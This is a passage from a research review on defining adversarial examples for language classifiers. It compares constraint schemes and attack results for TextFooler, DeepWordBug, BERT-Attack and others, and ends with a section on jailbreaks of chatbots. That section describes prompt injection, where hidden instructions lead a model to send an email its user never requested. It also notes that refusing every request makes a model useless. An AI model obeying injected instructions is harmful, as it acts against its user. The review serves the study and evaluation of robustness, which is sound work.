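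The completed AdvGLUE benchmark contains 4,978 examples, including some that people wrote. ELECTRA, a strong model, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tests and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues selected the examples for their ability to fool models, so the gap doesn't measure how often attacks succeed on ordinary texts.

AdvGLUE also shows that a benchmark can omit the non-suspicion constraint. Some of its examples add a random web address or repeat "and true is true" five times after a sentence. Anyone would notice these additions, but they don't change the correct answer, so they fairly test whether irrelevant material distracts a model.

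### Training on misspellings and synonym swaps

Extra training data also needs correct labels, but it's less clear whether the texts must look realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on "unrealistic" examples, which take less compute to generate, can protect a model against "realistic" ones. They used DeepWordBug's misspellings as unrealistic examples and TextFooler's word substitutions as realistic ones.

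They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one round on ordinary texts and four rounds on adversarial examples. They then attacked it with TextFooler and with PWWS, which also replaces words but played no part in the training. The table gives the model's accuracy under attack:

| Texts and attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
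| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News topics, PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but training on word substitutions always helped more. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the largest gap as 16.94 points, for offensive tweets under PWWS, but the gap on the same tweets under TextFooler was 24 points.

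Training on more misspelled examples, over 20 rounds instead of five, still didn't make the models as robust as those trained on TextFooler's examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a possible reason in the model's internal representations of the texts, where TextFooler's examples were spread over a wider area, including parts that the misspelled examples didn't cover.

The results are less clear about realism. Dyrmishi and colleagues call an attack realistic if it meets all four of Morris and colleagues' constraints, and they assume that synonym attacks do. But when Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler, a synonym attack, its texts often failed those constraints. DeepWordBug's misspellings are close to what Chen and colleagues found real attackers using, so DeepWordBug may be the more realistic attack for an abusive post.

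The two attacks used for testing also replace words, so TextFooler's training examples resembled those attacks more closely. The experiment didn't test models trained on word substitutions against misspellings. A safer conclusion is that training on one kind of perturbation gives only partial protection against another.

The same study found different patterns outside text. Unrealistic examples protected the model as well as realistic ones did when the task was detecting traffic from networks of hijacked computers, but they gave little or no protection when it was detecting malware. Saving time is also a weaker reason to use unrealistic examples in text than in malware detection. DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example and TextFooler took 0.7, while the realistic malware attack took more than 22,000 times as long as the fastest unrealistic one.

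### Where the two sides disagree

Zhang and colleagues want stricter requirements for practical attacks, which they say should be hard to notice and preserve both grammar and meaning. They argue that people and grammar checkers can easily spot misspelled words and broken syntax, so such changes are unlikely to defeat a real system. Raina and Gales call imperceptibility "necessary" for adversarial attacks in general.

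In practice, researchers replace this requirement with a measurable proxy. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that imperceptibility is hard to measure in text and, following Raina and Gales, limits a distance between the original and perturbed inputs as a proxy. An attack described as imperceptible may therefore satisfy only a much weaker constraint.

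Both sides agree that an attack must preserve the meaning that matters to the attacker, and Chen and colleagues list this among their highest priorities. They also mostly agree about false news, where unnatural writing could make readers suspicious. They disagree about attacks that still work when people can see the alteration. For example, Zhang and colleagues' rule would exclude a misspelled insult that its target still understands.

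A rule that requires natural writing wherever people read the text is therefore too broad. Readers' suspicion can stop a plagiarist or someone spreading false news, but it doesn't stop someone who distributes a pirated book or sends an abusive post, even though people read the altered text in those cases too. The fourth question, whether the attack would fail if the reader noticed it, separates these cases better than asking whether anyone reads the text.

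Part of the disagreement is factual. Zhang and colleagues expect software to catch obvious errors before they reach the model. Spelling correction filtered out most of DeepWordBug's examples in Dyrmishi and colleagues' test. But many harmless posts contain misspellings, so a platform can't reject every post that contains one. It would have to correct the text and classify it again. Testing ROCKET against a system that does this, and also removes repeated words, would show how much protection such filters give.

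The two sides almost reverse their positions on training data. Zhang and colleagues accept visible errors when the purpose is to make a model more robust, while Chen and colleagues say that training examples should be high-quality and only slightly changed. The existing experiments don't show which view is right, because Dyrmishi and colleagues compared two different kinds of perturbation, and the two training sets that Morris and colleagues used differed greatly in size.

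## Why no single definition has been agreed

Morris and colleagues began their 2020 paper by complaining that attacks on language models "lack a shared definition of what constitutes a successful attack". Researchers still use several definitions. The case that they can't settle on one rests on four claims:

1. No measurable distance between two texts matches what people notice.
2. Sameness of meaning is a matter of degree, and judges disagree about it.
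3. Different uses need different constraints.
4. An error presupposes a correct output, which some tasks lack.

All four are largely true, but each has a good answer.

### No distance matches what people notice

A reader may stumble over "Gargantuan character interaction" but miss a change from "rather special" to "rather singular", although both changes replace a single word. Automatic scores don't capture this difference. Tonni and colleagues found almost no correlation between readers' suspicion and eleven measures of similarity. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) had similar trouble measuring fluency. A version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable English sentences rated strings of unrelated words as very acceptable.

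For images too, a limit on pixel changes only roughly matches human perception, and researchers never settled on one size for it. Tests on handwritten digits have used 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255, or about 0.03, as an example. Researchers could still agree on the form of the definition and compare results at a given limit.

They could do this because a small pixel limit allows hardly any changes that alter the correct label, although it also excludes many that people would overlook. A model that changes its answer within the limit has therefore almost certainly made a mistake. Rando and colleagues call resistance to these small changes a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

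Even a one-word limit on edits to a text allows someone to add "not", which can reverse the correct label. A model can therefore be robust without keeping the same prediction after every one-word change.

A hand-checked list of replacements would solve this problem but would cover very little of the language. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked* that a model can handle "the film was good" and "the film was nice" correctly without being reliable on "an enjoyable thriller".

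### Sameness of meaning is a matter of degree

Raters often disagree about whether a change preserves the meaning, but that alone doesn't prevent a definition. A definition could use an average rating of 4 out of 5 as a cut-off, just as doctors use a cut-off for fever even though body temperature varies by degrees.

Raina and Gales use two cut-offs, so that borderline cases don't have to fall on one side or the other. For each text x, they define the smallest distance at which an attack succeeds:

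δ(x) = the minimum of G(x, x_adv) over all permitted x_adv that change the prediction,

where G is a measure of distance. They call x "attackable" if δ(x) is below a strict limit and "robust" if it is above a looser one. If the limits were 0.1 and 0.3, a text with a δ of 0.2 would be neither.

A convention would have to specify more than a number, though. Two studies from 2020 got very different results for TextFooler. Xu and colleagues asked paid raters whether one text was "a good paraphrase" of another. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, TextFooler was the only one of three attacks that did well, and raters found its texts slightly more natural than unaltered ones. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's Yelp texts averaged only 3.05 out of 5.

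The wording of the question may explain some of this, but some attacks were also more aggressive than others. Xu and colleagues capped the number of replaced words, so their attack lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.8% to 73.6%. Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler had a 93.2% success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews. An attack that is allowed to fail on difficult reviews can avoid the worst substitutes. A common cut-off would therefore require the same question and test conditions across studies.

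### Different uses need different constraints

No single list of constraints suits both a plagiarist, who needs natural prose, and someone posting abuse, who may not. But a single definition may still be possible, because perhaps the use determines only which adversarial examples matter, not which inputs are adversarial examples. The word "poison", for example, has one meaning even though gardeners and toxicologists worry about different poisons.

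Fenaux and Kerschbaum take this approach for images. They call an input adversarial if someone crafted it specifically to make a model give a wrong answer and it succeeds. They call an adversarial example "grounded" if it was made from a harmless original.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act similarly describes adversarial examples broadly, as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. It sets no condition on meaning, grammar or the size of the change. The Act can be this broad because it requires protective measures for high-risk systems rather than a comparison of success rates.

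Researchers who compare attacks need a narrower definition. A broad one can cover both an attack that misspells insults and one that rewrites news stories, but their success counts aren't comparable. The variety of uses is therefore a good argument against a single list of constraints, though it gives little reason to reject a single general concept.

The constraints might share a common form, because Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply their distinguisher to all five options that Gilmer and colleagues give an attacker. But each option needs its own distinguisher, and the programs now available for text are poor substitutes for human readers.

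### An error needs a correct output

Morris and colleagues start from an input that the model handles correctly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum assume a function that gives every input its true label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska imagine an "oracle" that always answers correctly and rejects any text outside the task.

One example of a rejected text is a recipe for mushroom risotto given to a classifier of film reviews. A real classifier with two labels has to call the recipe positive or negative, and neither is right. So even a simple classification task has inputs with no correct output.

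Translation has the opposite problem, because many outputs are correct. Suppose an attacker aims to change every word of a translation, and a small edit to a French message changes the English output from "Thank you" to "Many thanks". The attacker has met that goal, but both translations may be good.

An output can be clearly wrong even when many different outputs would be correct. For example, "please leave" is a wrong translation of "merci", although "merci" can be translated in several ways. A goal function could therefore test whether the output falls outside the acceptable set. This works for translation and for many summaries, but it is harder for a poem or a piece of advice, where people may disagree about what is acceptable.

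### What the claims rule out

Together, the four claims rule out a single set of constraints and thresholds for every task and purpose, but they leave open a common form of definition with different settings, as image researchers have.

These difficulties do not prevent agreement on a particular task. For attacks on English film reviews, researchers could agree on what to ask raters, how many raters to use, a minimum score and a rule for deciding whether the label has changed. Some of these choices would be arbitrary, but they would make results comparable. Recent papers still use their own settings, so part of the disagreement comes from a failure to coordinate rather than a problem with the concept.

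### Four criteria for a good example

Xu and colleagues define a good adversarial example in text as one that fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads fluently and keeps its original label. They argue that images need only the first two properties, because a small change is unlikely to make an image unreadable or turn a picture of a panda into one of a gibbon.

Without the condition that the correct label stay the same, attacks on text would be trivial. An attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" to change a sentiment classifier's answer, or replace the year in a passage when the question asks for a date. Xu and colleagues leave it to human judges to decide whether this condition is met because they consider it "inherently a human decision".

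They use programs for the other three. They measure similarity with BLEU and the sentence encoder USE, and fluency with a language model called XLNet:

fluency(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8,

where P(s) is the probability that XLNet gives the sentence s, and |s| is its length. The divisor offsets the tendency of longer sentences to have lower probabilities. For a 25-word sentence it is 5^0.8, or about 3.6. The researchers then compare the scores of the original and perturbed texts.

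Morris and colleagues held the constraints fixed and compared success rates. Xu and colleagues instead compared the quality of the texts when different attacks had lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The table gives some of their results for one classifier on short Yelp reviews. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose word swaps, while FGM shifts the word vectors and takes the nearest real words.

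| Attack | Accuracy after attack | BLEU (0–100) | USE similarity (×100) | Change in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 92.5% | 92.6 | 66.5 | −3.7 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 |
| TextFooler | 86.5% | 92.6 | 88.7 | −1.8 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 |
| FGM | 93.0% | 34.6 | 17.4 | −25.9 |
| FGM | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 | −34.5 |

Each attack produced worse texts when it fooled the classifier more often. HotFlip's texts had high BLEU scores, but raters considered them poor paraphrases. The sentence encoder's scores matched the raters' judgments more closely than BLEU did.

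Xu and colleagues conclude that all the attacks "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of some reviews, and they describe this as a trade-off with attack success. But they report that raters agreed more often with the original sentiment at the stronger setting, the opposite of what a trade-off would produce. They had only 50 texts for each attack and setting, so the difference could be chance.

The four criteria make a good checklist, but they don't settle borderline cases because Xu and colleagues set no minimum for similarity or fluency. Two researchers could accept the criteria and still disagree about whether "Gargantuan character interaction" meets them.

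### Similarity scores and distances

Hauser and colleagues give a definition that a program can apply. The original is a correctly classified text, and the perturbed text is an adversarial example if the prediction changes and

sim(x, x_adv) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold. Raina and Gales require a changed prediction and a distance below a limit, G(x, x_adv) ≤ ε. They also restrict the permitted changes in advance, for example to synonyms.

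These two conditions can be the same rule. If similarity is the cosine between two sentence vectors and distance is 1 minus that cosine, a minimum similarity of 0.878 is a maximum distance of 0.122. Raina and Gales call the rule a limit on "imperceptibility", but that name doesn't make it any better at predicting what readers perceive.

Neither definition requires the correct label to stay the same, so both can include second-order examples, in which the classifier is right to change its answer. Hauser and colleagues use the formula to describe the attacks they criticise.

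The lack of a common measure also makes it harder to predict which texts are easy to attack. Raina and Gales trained a program to do this. It worked on new texts and on a model that wasn't used in training, but not when they switched to a different attack. They attribute this to inconsistent definitions of imperceptibility, since a text that is easy to attack under one attack's rules may not be under another's.

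Another possible definition has only two requirements: people give the text its original label (validity), and it reads like ordinary writing (naturalness). Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey of 378 readers measured roughly these properties. This definition is short and leaves both judgements to people, but it still needs a cut-off for each. It also excludes an obviously misspelled insult that gets past a filter.

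### Testing for the right change

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object to a more basic assumption of most robustness tests, that a model's answer should stay the same after a small change. They propose testing whether the answer is correct after a change that follows a linguistic rule, even if that change alters the correct answer.

For example, a rule for negation might turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". If p is the model's usual performance and p′ is its performance on the new texts, the model is robust to the rule when

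the average of p′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. With a usual accuracy of 90% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the model would need at least 85% on the negated texts. They call this semantic robustness. Replacing words with their neighbours can be one of the rules, so the definition also covers the usual word-swap tests.

Four kinds of small neural network each classified about 90% of ordinary film-review sentences correctly. On sentences with negation, built from templates, their average accuracy was only 40% to 48%. BERT did much better, scoring about 79% on negation, 70% on reviews with mixed sentiment and 84% on sarcasm.

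Training for the older kind of robustness, by applying the interval method to small changes in the word vectors, helped little. The simplest networks went from 40.3% accuracy on negation to 38.5% or 42.5%, depending on the size of the allowed change. Another type improved from 37.5% to 49.5% or 47.2%, which is still no better than guessing.

The researchers chose templates whose labels they considered known, which avoids the need for a perfect oracle but doesn't remove disagreements about the correct answer. For example, one template can produce "This horror movie is not very boring", which they label positive, though many readers would call it faint praise at best.

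Semantic robustness also describes a model's average performance rather than a single text, so it complements a definition of adversarial examples instead of replacing it.

### Three texts under different definitions

The table applies the definitions to three texts. TextFooler produced the "Gargantuan" and "motorbike" texts, and each changed BERT's label from positive to negative. The third text, "The movie was not good", is a hypothetical case in which an attacker added "not" and the model kept the label "positive".

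| Definition | "Gargantuan character interaction" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | "The movie was not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any input designed to cause a mistake | Yes | Yes, even if "negative" is now correct | Yes |
| Changed prediction and high similarity score | Yes, at TextFooler's settings | Probably, at TextFooler's settings | No, the prediction stayed the same |
| Fools the model, similar, fluent, label kept | Doubtful, because the phrase is odd | Doubtful, because the label may have changed | No, the correct label has changed |
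| Goal function and a semantics constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Goal function and all four types of constraint | No, it looks altered | No | No |
| Validity and naturalness | Doubtful | Probably not | No |
| Semantic robustness to negation | Not covered | Not covered | Counts as an error |

("Probably" allows for TextFooler's habit of comparing each new version with the previous one, so a text with three swaps might fail a comparison with the original.)

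The negated sentence shows the largest gap. The model's answer is clearly wrong, but five of the seven definitions exclude this case because they only cover answers that change when they should stay the same, and here the model's answer should have changed but didn't. Researchers who use those definitions would have to count it as an ordinary error.

### How the wording drifts

Even researchers who cite the same definition can enforce different rules. Morris and colleagues define overlap constraints as limits on similarity "at the character level". Chiang and Lee cite them but describe the requirement as sufficiently high "word-level overlap".

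Limiting character edits and limiting word changes can give opposite results. Changing "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" takes six character edits but changes only one of the three words. Changing it to "Graet charcter interacton" takes only four character edits but changes all three words. A limit of five character edits would accept the misspelled version and reject "Gargantuan", while a rule that at least half the words must stay unchanged would do the reverse.

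Morris and colleagues (2020) contributed to the confusion by including BLEU among their examples of overlap measures, although BLEU counts sequences of words.

Morris and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an adversarial example must meet all four types of constraint. In their introduction, they write that adversarial examples "may follow" them, depending on the context, but their abstract defines a successful example as one that fools the model and "follows four proposed linguistic constraints". Chiang and Lee restate the constraints more strictly than the introduction does, listing all four as requirements that "must be met" for an example to be valid.

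Requiring all four constraints matters little for Chiang and Lee, who study synonym substitution, because Morris and colleagues classify synonym attacks as aiming to meet all four. But Morris and colleagues exempt misspelling attacks from the grammaticality constraint and paraphrasing attacks from the edit-distance constraint, so a rule that requires all four would exclude both kinds. Dyrmishi and colleagues applied such a rule when they called misspellings "unrealistic".

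### The incentive to stay loose

Looser constraints raise an attack's success rate, so a researcher who chooses the definition also influences the score. Hauser and colleagues believe that so many attacks fail to preserve meaning because researchers have paid too little attention to it, as record success rates are easier to publish.

BERT-Attack and BAE show why the choice of constraints matters. Both attacks take substitutes from BERT's predictions, but BERT-Attack sets a far lower minimum for sentence similarity. On news stories, BERT-Attack succeeded 79.4% of the time and BAE 14.3%. The attacks differ in other ways too, but a reader who saw only the success rates would probably think BERT-Attack had the better method. Human raters considered both attacks' substitutes poor.

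Hauser and colleagues would rather see an attack with a 10% to 20% success rate, valid examples and a good analysis than one that reaches 80% to 90% with nonsensical words. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't test it, for example by comparing published papers with rejected ones. Researchers who propose defences have the opposite incentive, since strict constraints make a model look more robust. A standard that neither attack nor defence researchers chose for their own experiments would help with both problems.

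### Models that generate text

The definitions above suit a classifier with a short list of labels, but a chatbot can produce almost any text. An attacker may want it to ignore its safeguards and produce something harmful. Rando and colleagues argue that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones.

One reason is that an attack may have no original input. In an attack on an image classifier, the attacker must keep a picture of a cat recognisably a cat, because replacing it with a dog would change the correct answer. But if a chatbot should never give out certain dangerous information, no change to the request makes that output correct. The attacker can therefore write the request from scratch, with no original to compare it with.

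Semantic and edit-distance constraints cannot apply when there is no original input to compare against. Rando and colleagues see this as a drawback, because a common limit on inputs also let researchers compare attacks and defences. Not every input that leads to harmful text can count as an attack. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the result shows no interesting weakness. Researchers have no general rule for excluding such trivial cases.

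Success is also harder to measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it is harmless. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

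A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a test of a defence must also check whether the model remains helpful. For a classifier, accuracy on ordinary inputs measures this, but there is no single equivalent for a general-purpose model.

Some attacks on these models have a clear measure of success. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. If the model then sends an email its user never asked for, the attack has succeeded. A researcher can check this without knowing the one correct output.

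The older definition also still works for some uses of generative models. If a question has a known answer, researchers can reword the question, check that its meaning is the same and see whether the model now gets the answer wrong. The definition stops working mainly when the attacker writes an input from scratch or when people disagree about what counts as a failure.

Rando and colleagues also present several replies to their argument, including that the field looks harder only because researchers have moved from artificial problems to real ones. Researchers could still study artificial problems with language models, such as attacks limited to a fixed number of added words or to small changes in a sentence, but have mostly chosen not to.

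Another reply is that the task is simpler for chatbots than for classifiers, because some outputs are never acceptable. A classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain content altogether. Rando and colleagues answer that it is still difficult to define what the model must never produce, because the same knowledge can take many forms.

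Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones and doubt that current tests can measure progress reliably.

They recommend that a paper state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or advance scientific understanding. A security paper can be useful without a precise definition of harm if the danger is clear. For scientific work, they favour narrow, well-defined problems, even artificial ones. Research on bounded changes to text would still fit this approach, as long as nobody presents such changes as a full account of what attackers do.

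### Whether the 2020 scheme is a definition

Morris and colleagues' "unified definition" covers the earlier definitions for altered texts, because its constraints can be any yes-or-no tests. A similarity threshold is one constraint. Raina and Gales's definition needs two, one for the permitted changes and one for the distance. Xu and colleagues' criteria also fit, once someone sets minimum scores for similarity and fluency.

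This flexibility also means the scheme can't settle a disagreement about a particular text. Two researchers can both follow it correctly when one chooses a semantics constraint and accepts "Gargantuan character interaction", while the other adds non-suspicion and rejects it.

It requires an original input that the model handles correctly, and the correct output must stay the same after the input is changed. These requirements exclude messages written from scratch and the negation tests of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska. But it sets no general limit for overlap or non-suspicion.

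The four-constraint scheme is therefore better described as a template for definitions, with a shared vocabulary. It is still useful because it lets researchers separate an attack's constraints from its search method. But to define its adversarial examples, a paper that cites the scheme also has to state which constraints it uses, how it measures them and where it sets each threshold.
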